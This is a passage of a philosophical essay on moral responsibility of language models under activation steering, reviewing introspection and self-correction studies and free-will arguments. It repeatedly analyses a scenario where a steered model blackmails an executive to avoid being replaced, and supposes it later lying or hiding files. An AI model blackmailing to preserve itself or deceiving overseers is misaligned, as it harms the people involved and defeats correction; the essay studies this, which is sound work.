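Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic has since released much stronger models. The publicly available Claude models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. In one demonstration, Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

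The injected concept also affected the model's answers in failed trials. With "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. With "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, it first denied detecting a thought, then used the word and corrected itself. Strong injections could take over the answer completely, as when the model, injected with "vegetables", wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

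Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. One was that steering just makes a model say yes to everything, but the same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Another was that the vector might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought about bread was just a way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey told the model that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was 18%, hardly different from before.

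The setting strongly favoured detection because the prompt described the intervention and asked about it directly. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and in 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

### A word put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Penfield's question about the hand. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of its answer (a "prefill"). Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

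Lindsey then repeated the test, but first injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations on the sentence, before the forced word. The model now often said that it had meant to say "bread". It also invented a story to connect the word with the sentence, as Delgado's patient may have invented his explanation about the slippers. In one case the story was so strained that the model abandoned it.

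In the control conditions, injecting a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the right word after the prefill. This suggests that the model compares the word with what its own earlier activations were leading up to, and treats the word as its own if they match. The web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a practical reason why such a check might develop during training. Users sometimes write the opening of a harmful answer for the model so that it will continue, and a model that can recognise words it did not generate is harder to trick in this way.

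The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the network, and the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts did not work here. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. A model that can detect a word inserted into its output may therefore be unable to detect a change to its activations, and in this experiment changing the activations made the check fail.

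### Does steering simply prompt the report?

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett object, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, that an injection could make a model give a correct report without the model having noticed anything. A "bread" vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread. When the model says that it is thinking about bread, the vector may have caused the words directly. They call this causal bypassing. (It differs from the bypassing of Beth's and Sally's judgment, because here the intervention bypasses the state that the report is supposed to be about.)

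This is a strong objection to counting a correctly named concept as introspection. It is weaker against a plain yes, since nothing about bread makes "yes" more likely. But steering could also produce a yes indirectly, as Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found with Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. Injections made the model lean towards "yes" when it was asked about injected thoughts, and by almost exactly the same amount when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

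The online essay *Introspection or entropy?* extends this criticism to 14 open models. On average, injections shifted answers towards "yes" no more on questions about injected thoughts than on factual questions, although some models showed large differences in one direction or the other. The essay argues that steering makes models less sure of whatever they would otherwise say, so a confident "no" moves towards "yes". In several models, a confident "yes" also moved towards "no".

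The essay also explains how Lindsey's control questions could miss such an effect. To use invented numbers, suppose an injection multiplies the odds of a yes by 1,000. If the odds that a model will say the earth is flat start at one in a million, they rise to one in a thousand, and the model still says no. If the odds that it will claim an injected thought start at one in a hundred, they rise to ten to one in favour. Counting answers would show an effect only on the second question, although the injection multiplied the odds equally on both. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this comparison on Opus 4.1.

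One way to weaken the objection is to stop steering before asking the question. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection, so the only trace left was in what the model had stored from the earlier tokens. The researchers could often tell from the model's late layers which of nine concepts had been injected. They recovered "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". A reply posted under *Introspection or entropy?* points out that the essay's experiments left the steering on during the answer, which adds noise and makes the concept's name more likely anyway.

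Asking where the injection happened also avoids the problem, since a tendency to say yes doesn't help a model pick a location. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. The same small Llama model that had failed the yes-or-no test was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could do this only when the concept was injected in the first few layers.

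Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, ran a similar test on ten tokens, with "none" as an eleventh possible answer. Three small models found the right one 44% to 66% of the time, averaged over several ways of labelling the tokens. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were responding to more than the size of the disturbance.

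These tests show that information about an injection can reach a model's answer by a fairly specific route, but not that the model represents the injection as something that has happened to it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) still holds that nobody can rule out causal bypassing without a clear account of the mechanism. Its approach is to train models to report small internal signals, such as the activity of a single neuron, whose exact location in the network lets researchers trace how the report comes about.

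### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

Other research groups soon tried Lindsey's main experiment on models that anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two of the largest such models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in up to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither model did so in the few dozen trials without an injection.

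The models were much worse at naming the concept, and never succeeded more than 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time, whatever the real one was. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answers, while right ones often took longer. When Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen only until the end of the prompt, it detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the injected concept much less when the injection was in a later layer. They conclude that the models detect something unusual, and name the right concept mainly because the steering eventually pushes them to say it.

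The answers to Lederman and Mahowald's control questions call for some caution. At one setting, the steered Qwen model claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was also as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. Lederman and Mahowald rely on the layers where the model said yes clearly more often to the question about itself than to any of the control questions.

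*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model. This may be partly because its further checks used layers 70 to 100, whereas Lederman and Mahowald got their best result at layer 30. The effect evidently depends a lot on the details of the experiment.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether models can tell interference with their activations from interference by other means. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its activations. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two kinds of interference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting that their state was odd, not that somebody had altered it. They add that reliable detection would not be enough to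 show introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large could be accurate without monitoring anything in their sense.

Research on how detection works gives some support to both sides. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two groups of features involved in detection in Gemma 3 27B. The first group, called gates, makes the model say no by default. The second responds to unusual activity along many directions and switches the gates off. Together they form a kind of anomaly detector that is more elaborate than a tendency to say yes and largely separate from the mechanism that names the concept.

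Models can't detect steering before developers train them to be assistants. Without that training, Gemma reported being steered about 40% of the time, whether or not it was. In another family of models, whose training stages are all public, the ability first appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers. None of this training was meant to teach models to detect steering.

### What a model registers and what it reports

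Some training seems to make the model less likely to report what it detects. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar by reading what their Qwen model would have answered if its computation had stopped early. Signs of the injection were strong in the later layers but faded in the last two or three. When they only asked the model about an injection, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% if there had been one and 0.2% if there had not. The probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8% after they gave it the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could in principle access its earlier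 activations.

A document about the history of introspection in human psychology helped much less. But the more helpful document didn't help every model, and it cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. The Qwen model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that someone had retrained it, so it doesn't seem to have identified what kind of interference it was reporting.

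Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their three small models. One group of components affects whether the model reports an injection, and another, later in the network, helps determine which location it names. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none", meaning no injection, even though the second group still carried information about where the injection was.

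### Resisting the push

Noticing interference would be more useful to an agent that could counteract it. Models have some control over their activations under ordinary conditions. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. The concept was more active when the models were told to think about it, but even when they were told not to, it was often more active than unrelated concepts. People have similar trouble when told not to think about something. Lindsey wasn't steering the models in this experiment, so we can't conclude from it whether they could suppress a steering vector.

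In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes resisted the steering while it was still on and returned to the question. For each feature, they chose a steering strength that made the first attempt poor but usually still intelligible. When asked how to calculate a probability, for example, the model began with standing, sitting and lying positions, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to optics.

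The model started again in 7.4% of its answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, which gives the overall rate of 3.8%. Without steering, it never started again in 7,892 trials. Recovery became rarer when the researchers set the 26 features linked with it to zero, but not when they did the same to comparable features chosen at random. Telling the model in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%.

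The first version of the paper, from February 2026, presented these results as evidence of dedicated circuits that check the model's output for consistency, and called the 26 features off-topic detectors. The version accepted at the machine learning conference ICML keeps the main figures and adds two experiments, but states both claims more cautiously. It describes the features only as associated with self-correction, because some of them are less active on off-topic text but still contribute to the effect.

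In the first, the researchers took the off-topic openings that Llama had written under steering and gave them to the same model without steering. The model started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. In comparable runs with steering, it started again in only 2% to 3% of cases. So the model doesn't need to detect the vector to start again. It can respond to the off-topic text itself, and steering makes it worse at this.

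In the second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues investigated why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, even though the vector is still pushing it away. Any on-topic text would help to some extent, because models tend to continue a text in the way it began. Under steering, the continuation scored 8.7 for relevance with nothing before it, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model had corrected itself. Ordinary continuation therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half could come from some internal resistance to the vector, or just from an explicit correction being better context than an ordinary passage.

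### Owning an act and being able to withhold it

The cases from people and from Claude can be arranged by whether a plan or urge came before the act.

| Case | What happened | Plan or urge beforehand | What the agent reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penfield, motor cortex | The hand moved | None reported | The surgeon did it |
| Desmurget, premotor cortex | A limb or the mouth moved | None reported | No movement |
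| Desmurget, parietal cortex, stronger current | Nothing moved | An urge, at weaker currents | A movement of their own |
| Claude, forced word | The word appeared | No | An accident |
| Claude, forced word and matching injection | The word appeared | Yes, put there by the researcher | A word it meant to say |

Claiming an act is neither sufficient nor necessary for it to be one's own. Desmurget's patients said they had made movements that never took place, and Claude claimed that a word the researcher had typed was its own. Someone who habitually interrupts people may sincerely deny having just done it, but the interruption was still theirs, and we can fairly complain.

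Whether people and models report an act as their own seems to depend mostly on whether it matches a plan, wherever the plan came from. If so, we should expect a model steered with "desperate" to say that it meant to send the blackmail email, because it would have planned the email under steering. Plum would say the murder was his own act for the same reason. Lindsey tested only single words, so this is a prediction, but it suggests that we should give little weight to a steered model's statement that an act was its own.

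Detection and resistance matter because we usually blame people only if they had a fair chance to avoid doing wrong. Someone who can notice a push and correct for it has a better chance than someone who can't. Harry Frankfurt denied that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. But his argument used examples in which a manipulator stands by and never has to intervene, whereas an engineer who steers a model does.

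Noticing an intervention can be separate from resisting it. Delgado had another patient whose hand closed under stimulation. Even when warned in advance and asked to keep his fingers straight, the patient couldn't, and he told Delgado that the electricity was stronger than his will. He knew what was happening, and it would be absurd to blame him for making a fist. Llama, by contrast, didn't need to sense the steering vector to return to the question. Rivera and Africa, whose work Zou and colleagues summarise, also found that models can learn to detect steering and that this is separate from resisting it.

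It may not matter much for blame that models notice an anomaly without knowing its content. If you feel strange after starting a new medicine, you can put off an important decision without knowing which way the medicine is pushing you. It matters even less that models confuse an injection with a misleading prompt, since both are reasons to slow down. A more serious problem is that models rarely seem to notice anything unless asked. Nobody asks Alex about injected thoughts in the blackmail scenario, and Opus 4.1 recognised the injected concept in only two of 50 trials when the question was vague.

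What the model has been told could therefore affect how much it is to blame. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive gambling, and a patient whose doctor has explained this has less of an excuse for ignoring the first signs than one who was never told. Similarly, a document about introspection let the Qwen model report something it had previously only registered. A model that could use such a warning would have less of an excuse for carrying on, but the same document made things worse for Llama 3.3 70B.

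The effect of prompting on resistance supports the same conclusion. One extra sentence nearly quadruples the rate of recovery, so the model probably could have recovered in some of the runs where it failed. Those failures look more like inattention than like the inability of Delgado's patient to control his fist. In most runs the model failed even with the instruction, and we can't tell which of those failures it could have avoided.

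These results may not apply to the blackmail email. Llama recovered by detecting that it had changed the subject, but a blackmail email written under the "desperate" vector stays on the subject of Alex's problem. The model would have to reread its draft and recognize that it was wrong before sending it, because a correction would come too late once the executive had read the threat. A model that writes out its reasoning first could do this, provided the steering has not also changed what it judges to be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards harmful content among the cases that nobody has yet tested for this kind of resistance.

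## Does it matter if the steering is weak, brief or occasional?

The engineer in the blackmail example uses just enough of the "desperate" vector to get a threat out of the model, and leaves it on the whole time. Real steering is often more limited. An engineer may use a low steering strength, add the vector at a few tokens or in one layer, steer only one conversation in a hundred, or use a method like capping, which changes nothing unless an activation drifts too far. These approaches limit different things, and some of the limits have little to do with blame, so a partly steered model is not necessarily partly to blame.

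The number of tokens and layers steered probably matters least. Bianco and Shiller studied the game in which a model chooses a number for points and the prompt adds pain or pleasure. A simple classifier could perfectly separate the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts within the first two layers, but steering along the pain-pleasure direction affected the choice most in the fifteenth layer. Steering at one layer and one token at a time was enough to shift the model's preference between two of the numbers. Steering in one well-chosen place can therefore have more effect than steering more widely elsewhere. Plum's neuroscientists also change one state at one moment, and it would be odd to think he has a weaker excuse because they left the rest of his brain alone.

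### How often a weak push makes the difference

Steering strength matters more. The reported blackmail rate was 22% without the "desperate" vector and 72% with it. If the two groups of runs were otherwise alike, at least (72 − 22)/72, or about 69%, of the steered blackmails would not have happened without the vector. Epidemiologists use a similar calculation to estimate the share of smokers' lung cancers that is due to smoking.

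The figure is a minimum because steering may also prevent some blackmail. A more desperate model might reveal the affair, as Claude did when steered strongly toward "anger", in a run where it would otherwise only have threatened to. The table gives three ways that 100 hypothetical pairs of runs could turn out. Both runs in a pair use the same emails and the same random numbers for picking tokens, but only one has the vector.

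| What happens in the pair | Steering never prevents blackmail | Steering prevents 10 | Steering prevents 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in both runs | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Blackmail only with the vector | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| Blackmail only without it | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Blackmail in neither | 28 | 18 | 6 |
| Share of steered blackmails due to steering | 69% | 83% | 100% |

All three columns fit the reported rates, so the true share could be anything from 69% to 100%. It is exactly 69% only if steering never prevented a blackmail. We can't tell from such a figure whether steering made the difference in a single threat, whereas Pereboom settles that question for Plum by stipulation.

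Weaker steering would change the outcome less often. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering adds to the log-odds of a behavior in proportion to its strength. Nobody has tested whether blackmail follows this equation. If it does, and full-strength steering raises the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, which adds about 2.2 to the log-odds, then half the strength would add about 1.1.

| Strength, compared with the experiment | Blackmail rate | Smallest share due to steering |
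|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 26% | 15% |
| One quarter | 33% | 33% |
| One half | 46% | 52% |
| Full | 72% | 69% |

At a tenth of the strength, up to 85% of the steered blackmails might have happened anyway, and steering is a poor excuse for something the model would have done without it. The unsteered rate matters too. If a better-behaved model blackmailed people once in a thousand runs without steering, full-strength steering would raise its rate only to about 0.9%, but would cause at least 89% of those blackmails. So the case that steering made the difference is stronger for a model that rarely misbehaves, even though steering seldom makes it blackmail anyone.

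In any one pair of runs, the vector either made the difference or it didn't, however weak it was, so these percentages don't mean that a single threat was 15% or 69% steered. Plum's neuroscientists also use the weakest push that will work, so philosophers who excuse him can't refuse to excuse a model merely because the steering was weak. But a weak push may be easier to resist, and some philosophers think that blame should vary with how hard it was to resist.

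### Blame in degrees

Montminy and Tinney (2018), in *Manipulation and Degrees of Blameworthiness*, combine the hard line with the soft line. They think Plum is to blame for killing White, but less so than an ordinary murderer, because the button made it harder for him to do the right thing. As De Marco and Cyr explain, Montminy and Tinney measure this difficulty by looking at nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone. Plum holds back in relatively few of the nearby worlds where he has a chance to kill somebody for personal gain.

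Researchers can test a language model in nearby worlds directly, by making small changes to the emails and counting how often the model holds back. The software would always pick the most probable token, so that restraint couldn't result from random sampling. The reported rates give a rough idea of what such a test would find. Claude held back in 78% of runs without the vector and in 28% with it. At a quarter of the strength, the same equation as before gives about 67%. On this view, strong steering would reduce the model's blame a lot and weak steering only a little.

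Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, reach a similar view by extending Fischer and Ravizza's theory. In their example, Marcia promises to pick you up at the airport but doesn't come, because she is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise to watch one of his favourite films on television. Marcia is still responsible, since she would have left her apartment to collect a million dollars or escape a fire, but she seems less to blame than Thomas. Coates and Swenson's explanation is that, if each deliberated in the way they actually did, Marcia's situation would have to change more than Thomas's before she responded to a good enough reason.

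We could apply this to the steered model by keeping the vector on and asking how much worse the consequences of blackmail would have to be before the model held back. If the vector were weak, slightly worse consequences would be enough to stop the model, so it would be nearly as blameworthy as it would be without steering.

At 15 units, a slightly bigger pay rise would have saved White. If the neuroscientists had used 30, saving her would have taken a much bigger change, so the measure surprisingly makes Plum more to blame at 15 units than at 30. That may be right, but then people who excuse Plum ought to become less sure that they should when they learn how small the dose was, and it isn't obvious that they do.

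Whether difficulty reduces blame also depends on where the difficulty comes from. Mele's killer Chuck, who trained himself out of his misgivings about cruelty, would spare his victims in very few nearby possible worlds, and nobody counts this in his favour. A better rule would be that difficulty reduces blame when it is an added burden that the agent isn't responsible for. This rule suits the steered model, because we can compare it with the same model without the vector to see how much difficulty the steering adds.

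Taylor Cyr argues that in some cases like Sally's, where someone is manipulated partway through life, compatibilists have to say that the victim is less responsible. That would be awkward for anyone who excuses Sally completely. But it would make weak steering easier to deal with, because we wouldn't have to find an exact strength at which a fully responsible model became blameless.

### Does reduced blame count against compatibilism?

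Patrick Todd uses the idea of reduced blame to argue against compatibilism. Imagine that you see Plum murder White and rate his blame at 7 out of 10. Then you learn that neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason as he did, and you lower your rating to 4. Todd thinks that opponents of compatibilism don't need you to lower it to zero. If the programmed Plum is no different in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, then determinism must reduce everyone's blame. And Todd can't see what feature of determinism would reduce blame without removing it. For example, if we are less to blame because our characters are partly the result of things beyond our control, then we shouldn't be to blame at all if they are entirely the result of such things.

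Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that compatibilists can accept that determinism reduces blame, because compatibilism only requires that some blame is left. Tierney adds that treating responsibility as a matter of degree helps compatibilists with the original argument, presumably because someone who feels that Plum isn't responsible may only be noticing that he is less responsible than usual. Khoury (2014), in *Manipulation and mitigation*, instead gives a parallel argument for compatibilism that he considers as powerful as Todd's, so that neither side gains an advantage.

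Todd's argument concerns people whom somebody designed from the start, so its closest counterpart in a language model is training. Whether it also affects steering depends on why steering reduces blame. If a weak vector lowers a model's blame from 7 to 6 because an outsider contributed to its decision, the model's blame should already have been below 7, since outsiders contributed far more through training. If the vector instead lowers blame because it made holding back harder than it had been for that model, that reason doesn't apply to the first round of training, since no earlier model existed for which holding back was easier. A compatibilist who wants to reduce blame only for steered acts should therefore appeal to the added difficulty and not to the outsider's contribution.

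### Puppets and lasting characters

*Three Concepts of Free Action* (Frankfurt, 1975) draws a contrast which suggests that a model steered for a year may have less of an excuse than one steered for a few seconds. Frankfurt imagined a devil or a neurologist who controls someone's mind in one of two ways. In the first, the controller produces each of the subject's states by a separate intervention. Frankfurt thought that this subject isn't a person at all, because nothing in his own nature connects one moment of his life with the next. In the second, the controller gives the subject a stable character and then mostly leaves it alone, so that his later behaviour comes from that character. Frankfurt saw no reason why this subject couldn't be morally responsible.

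McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, lists Frankfurt among the nonhistorical compatibilists, who think an agent's responsibility doesn't depend on how it came to be as it is. McKenna argues that their view is still defensible.

A constant vector looks more like part of a model's stable character than like outside manipulation. An engineer who adds the same vector at every token could get the same behaviour by editing a bias, so the steered model behaves just like one built slightly differently. Suppose a company runs a negotiating assistant for a year with a vector for ruthlessness always on. Its customers have never used any other version. Its ruthless decisions are consistent with each other, and anyone familiar with the assistant can predict them. If the company instead turns the vector on for ten seconds, the resulting ruthless message is unlike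 everything else the assistant writes.

If we blame agents for acts that express what they are like, an assistant steered briefly has a better excuse than one steered for a long time. We treat people similarly. We may forgive a friend for snapping at us on his first afternoon on a new medicine, but if he has been bad-tempered for ten years, we tend to see the temper as his own, even if his brain chemistry explains it.

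Frankfurt wouldn't excuse every briefly steered act, though. His contrast depends on how often the controller has to intervene afresh, not on how long the effects last. A vector that stays on for a year is a single intervention. To control the model like a puppet, an engineer who wanted a particular email would have to choose a new push for every token. Jin and colleagues' method comes closer to this than a fixed vector does, because it computes a new direction for each token, but a trained network supplies the directions, so nobody has to intervene again. Pressing Plum's button once isn't like controlling a puppet either, and Frankfurt would ask only whether Plum wanted to act on the desire that moved him. Frankfurt's contrast therefore makes constant steering a poor excuse. Brief steering is a good excuse only if we also assume that blame requires an act to fit the agent's lasting character.

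How long an intervention lasts is also separate from how much of the mind it changes. McKenna calls manipulation local if it gives someone a particular belief or desire, and global if it changes a large part of their psychology. He says arguments against compatibilism use the global kind. A steering vector for desperation is probably closer to local, even if it stays on for a year, because the model would keep most of its old character. Desperation can still affect many decisions, though.

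Some philosophers deny that a lasting character makes the subject responsible. McKenna quotes Robert Kane's objection, which draws on *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its citizens can do whatever they want, because others have conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. Nobody coerces or punishes them, and they are wholeheartedly content. Kane thinks they lack a deeper kind of free will because they didn't originally create their own purposes. A permanently steered model might be like them.

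David Blumenfeld (1988) would also reject Frankfurt's contrast. De Marco and Cyr cite him for an early argument of Pereboom's type, based on the best explanation of why victims of manipulation aren't responsible. If the best explanation is that causes beyond their control determine what they do, it applies equally to the subject with the stable character and to the puppet, and it doesn't matter how long the steering lasts.

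In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) defends Frankfurt using a short story by Greg Egan. Its narrator, Mark, cannot enjoy anything because of brain damage. Doctors give him an artificial network based on the brains of about 4,000 dead men, and at first he finds nearly all music wonderful and everyone around him beautiful. Software then lets him change his own tastes with an imaginary slider. He turns off his interest in other people for a week, and turns it back on when a woman called Julia walks into the bookshop where he works. Mark wonders whether he really chose her. Cyr answers that everyone starts life with a character they had no control over, so if that made freedom impossible, nobody could ever become free.

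A language model's first character also comes from other people, whose writing it learned from. If a company adds a constant vector before anyone uses the model, Cyr's argument suggests that the model is no less able to be free than it would have been without the vector. The argument is less convincing if the company adds the vector later. Everyone has to start with some character, but people excuse Sally because hers was replaced partway through her life, which doesn't happen to everyone.

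It can also be unclear whether steering is brief. Steering that lasts for one whole conversation takes up a tiny part of the time the network is in use. But if the responsible agent is a character that exists only for that conversation, the steering lasts for its entire life. The character is then closer to Plum in the case where neuroscientists programmed him at birth than in the case where they control him with a button.

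### After the steering has stopped

Occasional steering doesn't raise new problems if the conversations are separate. If an engineer steers one conversation in a hundred, the steering gives the model no excuse in the other 99. The mere possibility of steering isn't much of an excuse either. At the reported rates, 10,000 conversations would include 72 threats in the 100 steered conversations and 2,178 in the 9,900 unsteered ones, so about 3% of the threats would come from steered conversations.

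Problems begin when the steering stops but its results remain. Suppose the engineer adds the "desperate" vector only while the model is planning what to do about its replacement. The model plans to collect proof of the affair, write a threat and send it at five o'clock. The engineer then removes the vector, and the model carries out the plan.

De Marco and Cyr distinguish direct responsibility for an act from derivative responsibility, which an agent has because it is responsible for something else, such as an earlier act. A driver who was too drunk to brake in time may be derivatively responsible for the crash because he chose to get drunk. If the steering excuses the model for making the plan, the plan can't make the model derivatively responsible for sending the threat. Any blame for the threat has to be direct and rest on what the model did after the engineer removed the vector.

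There is a good case for direct blame, because the plan is now a piece of text that the model can compare with the emails and reject. Suppose the neuroscientists' button made Plum decide on Monday to kill White on Friday, but its effect wore off by Tuesday. If he still kills her after three days of thinking normally, the manipulation is not much of an excuse.

However, the model may have had no comparable chance to reconsider. With the steering off, McKenzie and colleagues' Llama model abandoned at most 13.5% of the off-topic openings it had written under steering. A model might be quicker to abandon a harmful plan, since blackmail is much more serious than drifting off topic. But the result suggests that removing a vector doesn't by itself make a model reconsider what it has already written.

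The steering may also persist in the results that the model has stored from earlier tokens. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' injections left traces there after the vector was removed. If the model sends the threat because of such traces, the steering is still affecting it, and the model can't inspect the traces the way it can inspect the plan.

An engineer could find out whether the plan's wording or the stored results led to the threat by deleting the stored results and having the unsteered model reprocess the whole conversation from the text. If the model still sends the threat, it is in much the same position as an assistant who finds a plan for blackmail on the desk and carries it out. If it sends the threat only when the stored results are left in place, the steering is a stronger excuse. The plan's wording would be the same in both runs, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the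 stored results.

A plan in the model's own words may still carry more weight than somebody else's. People don't reconsider every decision they made the day before, and they usually assume they had their reasons. This might reduce the blame for carrying out a plan that looked harmless, such as moving files to a folder that the executive could not see. It reduces the blame much less when the plan is openly meant for blackmail.

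Later acts can also go beyond the plan. If the executive asks who sent the threat and the unsteered model lies, the steering explains why the model had something to hide, but the lie is a new decision. Similarly, if the model scheduled the email under steering and then has an hour without steering to cancel it, whether it is to blame for not cancelling is a separate question.

An agent can also have derivative responsibility for an act done under steering because of a choice it made beforehand. Mark moved the slider himself, so he may be responsible for what his new tastes lead him to do, at least where he could have foreseen it. A model that asked for a vector and knew what the vector might make it do would be in a similar position, but the model in the blackmail example had no say in whether it was steered.

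### Interventions that never happen

An engineer may also set up an intervention that never takes place. Frankfurt invented a famous example of this kind in 1969 to attack the principle of alternative possibilities. Under that principle, people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020).

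An essay published by the IEET, a think tank that studies new technology, describes an American voter called Donald. A party worker who wants him to vote Democrat has secretly put a device in his head. The only thing that could turn Donald against the Democrats is thinking about the prospect of defeat in Iraq just before he votes. If he does, the device will force him to vote for them anyway. He never thinks about it and happily votes Democrat, so the device does nothing. Donald could not have voted any other way, but he still seems responsible for his vote. The party worker is a counterfactual intervener, someone who would have intervened if things had gone differently.

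Defenders of the principle have two main replies. One is that Donald did have an alternative of a sort, because he could have started to think about Iraq. The other is that the example assumes an early sign in the brain determines how he will vote. People who believe free will requires indeterminism won't accept that assumption.

Pereboom designed an example to avoid both replies. Joe is deciding whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. Only moral reasons could stop him, and only if he first paid them enough attention. He can choose to do so, but might still cheat. A neuroscientist has put a device in Joe's brain that would make him cheat if it detected that much attention. Joe never pays that much attention and cheats on his own, without any earlier cause determining his choice. He still seems to be to blame. He could have paid more attention to the moral reasons, but that alone would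 not have made him blameless, so Pereboom doesn't think this alternative can explain why he is to blame. The essay's author was less sure at first, and wondered what had made Joe so selfish, but the idle device has nothing to do with that.

Lee and colleagues' conditional steering could reproduce Joe's situation in a model. An engineer would set the gate to open when the model starts to dwell on the harm to the executive, and use enough of the "desperate" vector to guarantee blackmail. Suppose the model writes the threat without considering that harm. The gate stays shut, and the engineer can check a log to confirm that the system never added the vector. The engineer can also turn off the conditional steering, rerun the scenario with the same random numbers, and get the same threat. The conditional steering contributed nothing to the threat, so it doesn't excuse the model.

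Capping that never triggers is similar, since the output is the same as it would have been without the cap. Developers use capping to prevent bad behaviour, so the question will more often be whether the model deserves credit. Suppose a capped model gently corrects a deluded user and the cap never triggers. The model deserves as much credit as it would without the cap, even if the cap would have stopped it from encouraging the delusion.

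Capping as Lu and colleagues tested it, however, rarely leaves every activation in a reply unchanged. They set the floor at the 25th percentile and capped eight layers, so a 100-token reply has 800 activations that could fall below the floor. If each had a one-in-four chance of falling below it, independently of the others, the chance that none would is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The true chance must be far higher, because activations in the same reply tend to rise and fall together, but many ordinary replies will still get a few small pushes. Those pushes are weak steering, and whether they matter depends on whether the reply would have been different without them.

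An engineer could also combine weak steering with a backup program that increases the strength if the model hesitates. If the model never hesitates, the program does nothing, and only the weak steering can excuse the threat. This is so even if the program meant that the model could not have avoided making the threat, just as Donald's vote was his own even though he could not have voted Republican.

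## Who answers for a steered act, and what does it show about the model?

Excusing the model for the blackmail threat doesn't tell us whom to blame instead. If a faulty chip happened to produce the "desperate" vector, there may be nobody to blame. If an engineer added the vector to get the threat sent, the engineer is to blame, but that doesn't make the model innocent. De Marco and Cyr describe a worry that people mistakenly infer that a victim of manipulation is blameless because the manipulator is so clearly to blame. Mele tests for this by supposing that Diana, the goddess who designs Ernie, is insane and so not responsible. If we still excuse Ernie, our reason can't be that Diana is to blame.

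The engineer's responsibility for a steered act doesn't by itself reduce the model's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide between them. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, imagines that Charlie knows his friend Linus is trying to lose weight, and takes him to dinner next door to an excellent ice cream shop. Linus gives in. King thinks Linus can be wholly responsible for breaking his diet while Charlie is partly responsible for it too. So if steering reduces the model's blame, it must be because of what steering did to the model, not because the engineer is also to blame.

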